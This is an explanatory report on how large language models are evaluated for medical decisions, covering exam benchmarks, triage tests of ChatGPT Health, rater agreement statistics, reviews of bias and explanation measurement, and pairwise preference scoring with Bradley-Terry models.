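# Evaluating large language models for medical decisions: human preference, bias in predictions and the value of explanations

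## What does it mean to evaluate a language model for medical decisions?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a large amount of text to continue a piece of writing, which lets it answer questions, summarise documents and hold a conversation. A clinical language model is any such model used for a health care task, whether its developer built it for medicine or for general use. Evaluating one means measuring how good its output is for a stated purpose. Researchers have mostly done this by counting correct answers to exam questions. That count matters, but doctors and patients also read what the model writes, decide whether to believe it, and act on it.

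Many clinicians now use language models for medical decisions. In October 2026, Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published in *JAMA* the first large-scale count of this use. They studied OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians that draws on the medical literature. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that its monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About 52% of the queries concerned clinical decisions, mainly treatment and management, and 14% were about diagnosis. *When the answer will be there* (2026), a Nonalgorithmic blog post about the study, reports that questions about specialties other than the clinician's own made up 88% of the total in emergency medicine and at least 35% in every other specialty. Clinicians are probably least able to spot a bad answer to these questions. The study did not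 measure whether the answers were right, and three of its authors work for OpenEvidence.

Diagnosis is a minor use of AI in other data too. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 39% of US physicians said they used AI to summarise research and standards of care, 28% to summarise patients' charts and 17% to assist with diagnosis. Patients also use these models directly. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), OpenAI counted about 40 million people a day seeking health information from ChatGPT Health, its consumer tool, within weeks of the launch in January 2026.

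### The tasks

Exam-style questions are the oldest and cheapest way to test a model. The model reads a question, often with a vignette (a short written patient case), and picks from a list of answers. One widely used set, MedMCQA, has about 194,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams and mock tests, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks.

Prediction from patient notes starts from a hospital record instead. The model might have to output a diagnosis, the risk of death or the likely length of stay. Real records are long, and much of their content is irrelevant to the question. There are also far more possible answers. *Beyond MedQA* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of clinical decision tasks, points out that the standard international system of disease codes has about 70,000 entries, whereas an exam question has four or five options.

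With open advice, a patient or clinician asks a question in their own words and the model replies in free text. Many different replies can be good, so there is no answer key. Graders often use a rubric, a written list of criteria such as "tells the patient to call an ambulance if the pain returns". HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics that physicians wrote.

The last large group is summaries, such as a chart cut down to a page or a discharge note in plain language. The main worry is that the model leaves something out or makes something up. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) notes that automatic scores based on the words a summary shares with a reference text track factual accuracy only weakly. The survey sorts tasks by how much a model may do on its own, from explaining a term, through summarising and recommending,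 to preparing orders for a doctor to sign. Errors at one level carry over to the next, so a recommendation based on a faulty summary is likely to be faulty too.

### A patient with chest pain

An invented case helps show what there is to judge. A 58-year-old man with high blood pressure writes to a health chatbot. For three days his chest has felt tight when he climbs stairs, and the tightness goes away when he stops. Last night it came on while he was watching television and lasted twenty-five minutes. He has no pain now and wants to know how soon he needs to see someone.

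The model recommends that he see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It adds a paragraph of reasons: the tightness comes with effort and passes with rest, which suggests that narrowed arteries are limiting the blood supply to his heart; he needs tests soon, but this is not an emergency while he is free of pain.

The recommendation is wrong. Chest pain that starts at rest and lasts more than twenty minutes can mean a heart attack is under way or close, so he should go to an emergency department now.

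The model's reply to him contains three outputs that an evaluator can judge. The *prediction* is the decision the model outputs, here the triage level, meaning how urgently he needs care. The *generation* is the free text of the whole reply, which can vary in clarity, kindness and completeness. The *explanation* is the paragraph of reasons within that text, intended to show the reader why the model chose that level.

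Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) ran a test very close to this one in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They gave ChatGPT Health 60 vignettes between January 9 and 11, 2026, when, according to their log, it was running on a version of GPT-5-mini. The vignettes included new chest pain on exertion. In each prompt, they asked for an explanation of up to 150 words, one of four triage levels (stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, go to the emergency room) and a confidence from 0 to 100%.

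The model's explanations and the levels it chose did not always agree. One vignette described a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes whose blood results met the criteria for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid that calls for emergency care. In one reply the model called the pattern "most consistent with early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis" but still chose the 24-to-48-hour level. Someone who scored only the level would record one error. A doctor who read the explanation would see that the diagnosis was right but the advice was wrong, and could correct it at once, while the patient, who may never have heard of ketoacidosis, probably could not.

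Mount Sinai, where the team works, announced that the tool under-triaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. The figure is correct (33 of 64 replies), but it comes from two scenarios, and 28 of the 33 errors involved asthma. On four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, the tool made no such error in 128 replies.

### What an exam score leaves out

MedQA is the exam-style test that developers cite most readily. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, collected its questions from medical licensing exams and practice tests in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The English part has 12,723 questions, each with one right answer among four options. Where the original question had five options, the team deleted a wrong one at random. In a typical question, a 27-year-old man has pain on urination. The text gives his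 travel and sexual history, examination results and urine results, and the model must choose between chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis as the cause. The score is the share of questions the model answers correctly.

Guessing would score 25% on the test, and the best system of 2020 scored 36.7%. Models' scores now have almost no room to improve. GPT-5 scored 96.2% on a sample of 500 questions in late 2025, and in September 2026 OpenEvidence announced a perfect score for its new model Darwin, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*.

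Rewriting the chest pain case as a MedQA item would remove much of its difficulty. The question writer would supply the heart tracing and the blood tests, cut irrelevant details and list four options. In a first meeting with a patient, a doctor has to work out what to ask and which tests to order. Xiao and colleagues report that models do markedly worse on the same cases when they have to gather the facts themselves.

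The scoring is a bigger limitation for this report because it ignores the model's explanation. A model that picks the right letter earns the same mark whether it reasons well, gives a false reason or gives no reason at all. Even if the test asked for a reason with each letter, accuracy would still measure only how many letters were correct.

Direct evidence also shows that systems with similar exam scores can differ in the quality of their text. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) gave five systems the same 500 MedQA questions and 500 HealthBench prompts. On MedQA, OpenEvidence (as it stood in September 2025) scored 89.6% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 91.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On HealthBench, they scored 74.3% and 87.7%. Across all five systems, the general-purpose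 models did better than the clinical tools on completeness, communication and awareness of context, which a multiple-choice answer can't show.

A peer reviewer of the version of this comparison submitted to *Nature Medicine*, *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2026), wrote that the design and the inferences had "fundamental flaws". Vishwanath and colleagues concede that the public test questions may have been in the models' training data. The grader was GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, which is a reason to be cautious about GPT-5's first place on HealthBench, but less reason to doubt the gap between OpenEvidence and Claude. The published paper also covers real queries from physicians, and the general-purpose models did better on those too, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*.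 HealthBench does not measure patient outcomes, but these results make it hard to treat an exam score as a stand-in for the quality of what a model writes.

### Three questions about one reply

To find out whether clinicians prefer a model's text, an evaluator could show several doctors its reply to the man with chest pain next to another model's reply and ask which is better. Some would choose the first reply because it is clear and calm. Others would notice that it ignores the episode in front of the television and reject it. The value of their preference depends on how many of them noticed the omission.

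To check whether a patient's race or sex affects the triage level, the evaluator resends the same message with only that detail changed. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran every vignette for White and Black men and women. Among the urgent cases with a single right answer, the tool under-triaged 14.3% of the White patients and 17.0% of the Black patients. Comparing men with women gave the same two percentages. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with so few errors the study could have missed a large effect. Consistent advice can also be unsafe, as when a model tells every patient with this chest pain to wait two days.

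In the invented case, the model's reasons might help a doctor catch the error. Its paragraph mentions only pain that comes with effort, so a doctor who has the man's message to hand can see what is missing. But if the model had also written that last night's episode was brief and settled by itself, the level would be just as wrong, and the more complete paragraph might well reassure a busy doctor. How well an explanation reads doesn't show whether it helps someone decide, so measuring that takes a separate experiment.

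### When raters disagree

All three questions depend on human judgement, if only to decide the right triage level. In the ChatGPT Health test, three physicians classified each vignette independently and then agreed on an answer. For half of the 60 vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. Evaluators therefore need to know how much their raters agree. Raw agreement overstates their consistency, because two raters who both say "safe" most of the time will often match by chance.

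Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which independent raters give the same judgement, beyond what chance would produce. For judgements that fall into categories, the usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

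Suppose two doctors each read the same 100 replies to patients with chest pain and mark every reply safe or unsafe. They both call 60 safe and 20 unsafe. They disagree on the other 20, and each doctor calls ten of those safe. Raw agreement is 0.80. Each doctor said "safe" 70 times, so by chance they would both say "safe" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the replies and both say "unsafe" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Expected chance agreement, pₑ, is therefore 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52.

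The second row below shows the same two doctors with a safer model. They still split on 20 replies.

| Both say safe | Both say unsafe | Split | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 78 | 2 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

Ye and colleagues warn that kappa can fall sharply when one category is much more common than the other, even if the doctors agree just as often. This is common in medicine because dangerous answers are usually rare. A low kappa can mean that the raters were careless, that the criteria were vague, or only that few answers were dangerous, and readers need the raw counts to tell which. A high kappa doesn't show that the ratings are correct, because two doctors can make the same mistake.

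When raters score answers on a numerical scale, such as clarity from 1 to 5, researchers measure their agreement with the intraclass correlation. This is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from the raters.

Because doctors' time is expensive, many evaluators now use a model judge instead, which is a language model that scores or ranks other models' answers. They can check the judge with the same statistics, by treating it as one more rater and measuring how well it agrees with the doctors.

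## What have published evaluations measured, and what have they left out?

Most published evaluations of clinical language models have checked whether the answers are correct, and few have used records from real patients. A systematic review of 519 studies published between January 2022 and February 2024 found that 95.4% used accuracy as a main measure. Fairness, bias or toxicity was measured in 15.8%, and practical matters of deployment, such as cost and speed, in 4.6%. Only 1.2% measured calibration, meaning how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Data from real patient care were used in 5% of the studies, and the rest relied on exam questions, vignettes and questions written by experts.

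These shares mostly reflect what researchers reported in their abstracts. The reviewers sorted each study by its title and abstract, with GPT-4 as an extra reader, and turned to the methods section only when the labels conflicted. If a team tested for bias but didn't mention it in the abstract, the reviewers would probably have missed it.

### Real patients' data

A newer and larger review found a much higher share of studies using real patient data. In *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) used language models to help review 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025. Of these, 1,048 (23%) used real patient data, 1,857 used simulated scenarios and 1,704 used exam-style tasks.

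Some of the rise from 5% to 23% probably reflects actual change, because the newer count covers nineteen more months of a fast-growing field. But the two teams searched and sorted studies differently, so the rise does not reflect change over time alone. A study can also use real data without the model taking part in anyone's care, for example by running old discharge notes through it.

Later papers have also described the 5% figure differently. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *MedHELM*, report it as the share of studies that used electronic health records, a somewhat narrower category. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025), a review of 39 medical benchmarks, reports it as a share of 761 studies instead of 519.

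That benchmark review also reports that leading models scored 84% to 90% on exam-style benchmarks but 45% to 69% on benchmarks closer to clinical practice. The gap is a good reason to distrust exam scores, but its size means little because the ranges mix different models and scoring methods. A HealthBench score, for example, is the percentage of rubric points earned, not the percentage of questions answered correctly.

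### Three figures for bias

Depending on the review, 16%, 27% or 38% of studies assessed bias. The 16% is the figure from the 519 studies.

The 27% comes from Gupta, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Evaluation in Medical Applications of Large Language Models*. They searched medical databases, computer science archives and preprint servers for work from 2017 to June 2025. They found 278 studies that explicitly assessed bias and 757 that did not but met every other criterion. They describe retrieving ">1,800 records" for title and abstract screening and then assessing 3,664 full texts, though the full texts should be a subset of the records. One of the two numbers is probably an error.

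The rates of bias assessment by specialty are also odd beside the overall 27%: 11.7% in psychiatry, 9.8% in oncology and 6.5% in radiology. If the 338 studies in these specialties are among the total of 1,035, about 35% of the rest must have assessed bias. That is possible, since broad studies of general models may be more likely than radiology papers to include a bias test, but the 27% should still carry a wide margin of error.

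In *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) searched five databases in January 2025 and kept 247 studies. They sorted the results into 11 domains taken from Japanese government guidelines on AI for business. "Fairness and inclusiveness" came second only to accuracy, with 93 studies (38%). But the keywords for that domain include "concise", "comprehensive" and "acceptability" as well as "bias" and "fair". The 38% is therefore not a reliable measure of how many studies evaluated bias, because a study that asked doctors whether ChatGPT's answers were concise would also count.

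Fairness also had the lowest average score of the domains, 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. Matsuoka and colleagues conclude from this that models struggle to produce equitable answers, but the score can't support that conclusion if part of it measures length and completeness. They report a kappa of 0.985 for the sorting into domains, but this compares the domain labels with labels derived from the type of metric. No independent human coder checked the labels.

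Despite its flaws, the 27% figure is the closest to what a hospital would want to know, because Gupta and colleagues read full texts and required an explicit assessment. Their category is broad, though, ranging from counterfactual tests to clinicians' general judgements of whether an output is suitable. All these reviewers could count only what papers report. The true share may be higher, because some teams may have checked for bias, found none and not reported the check.

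### How people have rated the answers

Studies that ask people to judge a model's answers usually have few evaluators and few answers. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, reviewed 142 such studies from January 2018 to February 2024. For clinical decision support, where a bad answer can do the most harm, the median study had two evaluators and 22 answers. If a study of this size found no dangerous answers, the true rate could still be as high as 13% at the 95% confidence level.

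Many of these studies are also hard to interpret. In 41 of them, the researchers reported that evaluators did not know the source of an answer. In 20 the evaluators did know, and in 80 the researchers did not report whether they knew. Five of the 142 studies used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement, and three used the intraclass correlation. Tam and colleagues mistakenly list the t-test as a measure of agreement too. It compares averages, and two doctors can give the same average score while disagreeing about every answer.

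Panels have stayed small since then. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies published up to July 2025. At least 47 had five evaluators or fewer, and 22 of those had only one or two. Of the 45 studies on health information for the public, nine had panels that mixed clinicians with other people, such as patients or students. Nearly all the rest used only clinicians, although 20 of the 45 scored whether the answers were easy to understand.

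Yang and colleagues grouped everything the evaluators scored under accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency, with no category for bias. Under safety, 12 of the 71 studies scored whether an answer could cause harm. One scored whether it gave suitable warnings, although a warning to go to hospital would have been the most important sentence in the reply to the man with chest pain.

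Studies also use the same term for different measures. Yang and colleagues had to classify "usefulness" as relevance, completeness or clarity, depending on how each study defined it, and five studies did not define their measures.

Tam and colleagues propose QUEST, a framework for rating 17 qualities in five groups: how good the information is, how well the model understands and reasons, how it writes, what harm it could do, and how far people trust it. For clinical uses, they recommend at least 130 outputs and six evaluators. The evaluators train together, rate the outputs, discuss their disagreements and repeat the process until they reach a chosen level of agreement, such as a kappa of 0.7.

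This would be a clear improvement on two evaluators and 22 outputs. But the 130 comes from the upper end of what earlier studies had done, not from a calculation of how many outputs it takes to find a rare danger. Even if none of the 130 outputs were dangerous, the true rate could still be 2.3%. Because of the repeated discussion, the final kappa isn't evidence of independent agreement. It shows that these raters learned to apply the same rules, and other doctors might still disagree with them.

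In QUEST, evaluators rate an answer for bias by reading it. They can spot a stereotype in the text this way, but not unequal treatment, because someone who reads only the reply to a Black patient doesn't know what the model would have told a White patient with the same symptoms.

None of these coding schemes has a category for pairwise preference, in which a rater chooses the better of two answers to the same question. The closest item in Tam and colleagues' review is a count of 29 studies that compared models with one another. Chen and colleagues found 1,046 comparisons between models and humans, and the models did better in 33% of them, but these comparisons cover many kinds of task and score. It is therefore unclear how often researchers have asked doctors or patients which answer they prefer.

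### Explanations and clinicians' decisions

Explanations have had even less attention than bias. Matsuoka and colleagues found results on "explainability" in 15 of their 247 studies, but their keywords for it are words like readability, clarity and understandability, and a reply can be readable without giving any reasons.

QUEST comes closer, because one of its sample questions is whether an answer contains evidence of correct reasoning steps. A doctor can use that question to find bad logic. But a doctor cannot tell from reading an explanation, however carefully, whether it is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually drove the model's answer.

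Researchers have to study clinicians to learn whether a model or its explanations help them decide. Chen and colleagues found 19 prospective randomized trials among the 1,048 studies with real patient data. They probably classed experiments that randomize doctors but use invented vignettes as simulated studies, so there are likely more than 19 randomized studies in total. Some of the 19 may not be about clinicians' decisions. *Large language models in medicine* (Omar, Nadkarni and colleagues, 2024) identified 5 published and 22 ongoing trials, which included work on patient care, data handling and research assistance as well as decision support.

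In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled studies of clinicians working with models and still call the evidence "highly uncertain". They want preregistered trials that run at several hospitals during normal clinical work and prioritize measuring safety and errors.

The table sets out the counts for each dimension.

| Dimension | What reviewers found | What the count leaves open |
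|---|---|---|
| Preference | No category for pairwise preference in the 519-study review or in the schemes of Tam and colleagues, Matsuoka and colleagues and Yang and colleagues | How often raters chose between two answers |
| Bias | 16% of 519 studies; 27% of 1,035 (Gupta and colleagues); 38% of 247, with conciseness included (Matsuoka and colleagues) | How many compared outputs or errors between patient groups |
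| Explanations | 6% of 247 studies, counted through readability, clarity and similar terms (Matsuoka and colleagues) | Whether the reasons were faithful or told the reader anything useful |
| Real data | 5% of 519 studies; 23% of 4,609 (Chen and colleagues) | Whether the model was part of anyone's care |
| Effect on clinicians | 19 randomized trials with real patient data among 4,609 studies (Chen and colleagues) | How many of the trials measured clinicians' decisions |

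### What MedHELM added

Bedi and colleagues built MedHELM, a suite of medical benchmarks, to cover more of what hospitals do. They drafted a list of tasks, asked 29 clinicians to review it, and ended with 121 tasks in 22 subcategories. They then assembled 35 benchmarks, with at least one for every subcategory. They wrote 13 of the benchmarks themselves, and 12 of those use electronic health records. The suite also tests office work such as assigning billing codes, which only one of the 519 studies in the earlier review had examined.

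The 35 benchmarks are spread broadly but thinly across 22 subcategories, 15 of which have only one benchmark. Fourteen of the benchmarks are private, which protects patients and keeps the questions out of models' training data, but also prevents outsiders from checking the benchmarks.

Bedi and colleagues evaluated nine models. Average scores were generally higher for communication with patients (0.76 to 0.89) and writing clinical notes (0.74 to 0.85) than for decision support (0.61 to 0.76) and administration (0.53 to 0.63). The researchers attribute this to the models' strength in free text, but the scoring may be part of the reason. Three models acting as judges scored the free-text answers, while many of the structured tasks required an exact match, and generous judges would produce much the same pattern.

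Bedi and colleagues compared the judges with clinicians on 56 cases. The intraclass correlation between judges and clinicians was 0.47, slightly above the 0.43 among clinicians. But the 95% confidence interval for the 0.47 runs from 0.10 to 0.69, so the comparison is too imprecise to establish much. The correlation also wouldn't detect generous scoring, because the team first put every rater's scores on a common scale.

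In MedHELM, a model's "win rate" is the share of its comparisons with other models in which it had the higher benchmark score. DeepSeek R1 came first with 66%. The win rate doesn't measure human preference, because nobody chose between two answers. The main results compare models by task and by cost, but they don't separate results by patient group or measure whether an explanation helped a clinician.

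### Reporting checklists and US law

TRIPOD-LLM is a checklist for researchers who publish studies of language models in medicine. It has 19 main items and 50 sub-items; 14 of the main items and 32 of the sub-items apply to every kind of study. Under the checklist, authors should name the model and its version, describe the data, and explain how they prompted the model and processed its output. If people judged the output, authors should report the judges' qualifications and how much they agreed. The checklist also covers code sharing, fairness and the model's intended setting.

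Some researchers complete the TRIPOD-LLM checklist, as in *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* (April 2026), but reviews in two specialties found far less thorough reporting. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* (2026) covers eight studies. One cited TRIPOD-LLM, and none gave its prompts in full, so nobody could repeat any of the studies exactly. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied the checklist to 23 studies and found that few addressed fairness, bias or deployment.

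Better reporting would make the counts in the table more trustworthy. It wouldn't necessarily change what researchers measure, because a team can describe its methods perfectly without comparing two groups of patients.

US law doesn't fill that gap. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. In May 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule that applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools", a term broad enough to include a language model that advises on treatment. Hospitals, clinics and insurers covered by the law must make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

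The rule doesn't require any particular test or metric for bias, or set an acceptable difference between groups. A hospital could plausibly comply by asking the vendor about inputs and telling staff to be careful, without running a counterfactual audit, which changes only the patient's stated group and checks whether the output changes. The wording also suits a risk calculator with a short list of inputs better than a language model, because almost every clinical note gives the patient's age and sex, so almost any model that reads notes uses protected characteristics.

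The duties on decision support tools took effect on May 1, 2025. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity, but otherwise left these duties in place.

### Older models than the ones in use

Nearly all these results come from models that developers have since replaced. MedHELM appeared in May 2025, and its model versions with listed dates range from GPT-4o (May 2024) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). As of December 2026, those versions are about 21 to 31 months old. Model age can also vary within one paper. When the comparison of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 Pro was published in April 2026, Gemini 3 Pro was five months old and DeepSeek R1 was fifteen months old.

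Systematic reviews add a second delay. Matsuoka and colleagues searched in January 2025 and published in August 2026. Yang and colleagues ran their final search in June 2026 but included nothing published after July 2025. Neither review shows current practice, because the studies they cover date from 2023 to mid-2025 and many tested models that were already old.

The tested products also differ from the ones that clinicians use. OpenAI made 65.7% of the models in Chen and colleagues' review, and 70 of the 71 studies that Yang and colleagues covered tested ChatGPT. Results from a plain chatbot may not apply to OpenEvidence, which searches the medical literature before it answers. However, *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) covers 157 evaluations of models that retrieve documents, and more than half of those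 evaluations are on clinical question answering.

An error rate or a difference between patient groups applies to one version of one model, and the next version may be better or worse. Findings about people probably stay relevant for longer. If doctors tend to miss omissions in well-written answers, a newer model that writes even better is unlikely to change that.

Some of the delay in evaluating new models is avoidable. Researchers tested ChatGPT Health in January 2026, the month it launched, using vignettes that others can rerun on the next version. Bedi and colleagues estimate that one full MedHELM update for nine models costs $11,739, mostly for the models that act as judges. Panels of doctors take longer to assemble, so evidence on preference and on clinicians' decisions will usually be older than the latest exam score.

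## How is human preference over medical answers measured?

Researchers ask raters either to score one answer at a time on several criteria or to choose the better of two answers to the same question. In a scoring study, a doctor might give a reply to a man with chest pain 4 out of 5 for clarity and 1 for safety. In a choice study, the doctor would compare that reply with another model's and pick the better one. This choice, called a pairwise preference, ranks the two replies but doesn't show whether either is good enough to send.

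### Scoring one answer

In a scoring study, researchers collect each model's answers to a set of questions, remove anything that identifies the model and put the answers in the same format. Each rater reads one answer at a time and marks it on every criterion. The researchers then average the marks or count how many answers reach a chosen level.

Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, built a scoring tool with ten criteria: accuracy, safety, recognition of uncertainty, completeness, clarity, empathy, awareness of context, referencing, following instructions and avoiding coercion. Raters first imagine what an expert would have written, then mark each criterion on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. They start at the lowest mark and move up only if the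 answer has none of the faults that rule out the next one, so the worst fault sets the mark. A reply that overlooked the man's pain at rest would score badly on safety, even if the rest was well written.

Scoring shows where an answer is weak, and researchers can score a new model without comparing it to another. But raters differ in how strict they are, and good models tend to get similar scores near the top of the scale. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a study from Kenya, raters scored clinicians and five models on 11 criteria. Every model had an estimated chance above 90% of a high rating on every criterion, while clinicians had an 11% chance of a high rating for including all the critical information. The ratings distinguished the models from the clinicians but hardly from one another.

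### Choosing between two

The best-known choice study is Chatbot Arena, a public website whose creators planned to release 100,000 votes with *Chatbot Arena* (2024). *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure. A visitor writes a question, and the site shows answers from two models it has picked, labelled A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before choosing A, choosing B, calling a tie or marking both answers as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

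Differences in strictness matter less when raters compare two replies, because a harsh rater and a generous one can both prefer the same reply. But a dangerous reply can still win if the other is dangerous too. If both models tell the man with chest pain to wait two days, the kinder reply will probably get the vote, unless the rater uses the "both are bad" button.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, ran a more controlled version with 149 US physicians, who each got questions from their own specialty. For every question, software randomly chose two of four AI systems and randomised which answer appeared as A, because raters may favour the answer they read first. The physicians compared the answers on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. On each criterion, they chose one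 of five options, from "A is much better" through "about equal" to "B is much better".

Removing the systems' names isn't enough to blind physicians, because each system has its own citation style. Feng and colleagues therefore showed two-thirds of the physicians the text alone and the rest the text with citations. OpenEvidence led on verifiability by 26 percentage points without citations and by 60 with them. Its references may have made the answers easier to check, or some physicians may have recognised the tool, and the results can't be used to separate these explanations.

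How ties are counted can change a result a great deal. On accuracy, the physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in 15%, and tied them in the other 40%. OpenEvidence's win rate is therefore 45% of all comparisons, 65% if each tie counts as half a win, or 75% if ties are dropped. In *Large Language Models in the Clinic*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) counted ties together with wins when experts compared models with GPT-4, so their 85% preference rate for Llama 3 on hospital summaries doesn't show that the experts preferred Llama 3 to GPT-4.

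Researchers also have to divide their raters' time between covering more questions, which gives a better picture of what the model does in practice, and having more raters score each answer, which gives a better measure of agreement. Feng and colleagues covered 620 real questions with an average of 1.9 ratings each. In *GastroGPT*, a test of a model for gastroenterology, experts gave 2,240 ratings to answers on ten invented cases, or eight ratings per answer.

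### From votes to scores

A table of votes becomes hard to read once there are more than a few models, so researchers usually turn it into one number per model. A Bradley-Terry score is a strength estimated for each model from many pairwise preferences. The method dates from 1952. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) compares its use in chatbot arenas to ranking sports teams, with each model as a player and each vote as a match. If model A has score a and model B has score b, then:

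P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Equal scores give each model a 50% chance. Only differences between scores matter, so one model's score can be fixed at 0.

Suppose doctors compare three models' replies to patients with chest pain. They prefer A's reply to B's in 60 of 80 votes, and B's to C's in 60 of 90. C's score is set at 0. B's odds against C are 60 to 30, or two to one, so B's score is b = ln 2 = 0.69. A's odds against B are 60 to 20, or three to one, so a − b = ln 3 = 1.10 and A's score is a = 1.79. The formula then predicts that doctors would prefer A to C 86% of the time, although they never compared the two directly.

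Now suppose the doctors do compare them, and A wins only 42 of 70 votes, or 60%. No three scores fit all these results exactly. The usual method, maximum likelihood, finds the scores that make the whole set of votes most probable, which here are 0.92 for A, 0.31 for B and 0 for C.

| Pair | Votes for the first model | Wins the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 of 80 | 52 |
| B against C | 60 of 90 | 52 |
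| A against C | 42 of 70 | 50 |

The fitted scores match each model's total wins (102 for A, 80 for B and 58 for C) but don't match the results for any pair. This can happen when raters care about different things in different pairs. Perhaps A's replies are much clearer than B's, while C's replies are blunt but mention the ambulance. One score per model can't show that, so it helps when researchers also publish the results for each pair.

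The basic formula does not allow for ties. Feng and colleagues used the Davidson model, which extends it by adding a tie as a third outcome and making ties most likely when two scores are close.

Researchers can also add terms for style:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)))

Each x is a difference in style between the two answers, such as length, the number of list items or the amount of bold text. Each w is a weight that the software estimates together with the scores. For length, x might be the difference divided by the sum, so answers of 4,000 and 2,000 characters give 2,000 / 6,000 = 0.33. If raters tend to pick longer answers, the weight for length is positive, and a model that wins partly by writing more gets a lower score. This correction can go too far when an answer is longer because it includes a warning that the other one lacks, since it also removes some of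 the credit for the warning.

Elo, the rating system from chess, adjusts both models' scores after each vote and changes them more when the result is unexpected. Elo scores therefore depend on the order of the votes, whereas a Bradley-Terry fit uses all the votes at once.

### Early comparisons with doctors' answers

In Google's first Med-PaLM study, *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023), clinicians scored answers to 140 consumer health questions. They judged that 92.6% of Med-PaLM's answers agreed with the scientific consensus, compared with 92.9% of answers by other clinicians. Lay raters saw a larger difference in helpfulness, rating 80.3% of the model's answers as helpful, compared with 91.1% of the clinicians' answers.

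Google's researchers added pairwise choices when they evaluated the next version, Med-PaLM 2. According to *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), physicians who scored answers to the same 140 questions found Med-PaLM 2's answers roughly comparable to both Med-PaLM's and physicians' answers. The researchers then asked raters to compare answers directly on 1,066 questions. On eight of nine criteria, the raters favoured Med-PaLM 2's answers more often than the physicians'. Some of this clearer difference must come from the larger number of questions, not only from the switch to pairwise choices.

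The physicians' answers did better on the ninth criterion, inaccurate or irrelevant information. Length might explain both results, since longer answers can seem more thorough but also leave more room for mistakes. On the 140 questions, the median answer was 794 characters for Med-PaLM 2 and 337.5 for the physicians.

In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) gave the December 2022 version of ChatGPT 195 questions from Reddit's AskDocs that verified physicians had already answered. Three health professionals judged each pair of replies without knowing which was ChatGPT's. They preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of 585 judgements and rated its replies higher for both quality and empathy.

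This famous result is weak evidence about medical care. The chatbot's replies averaged 211 words, compared with 52 for the physicians' replies. The physicians were volunteers answering on a forum without access to the patients' records. The raters did not separately check whether the replies were accurate, and the people who had asked the questions were not among the raters.

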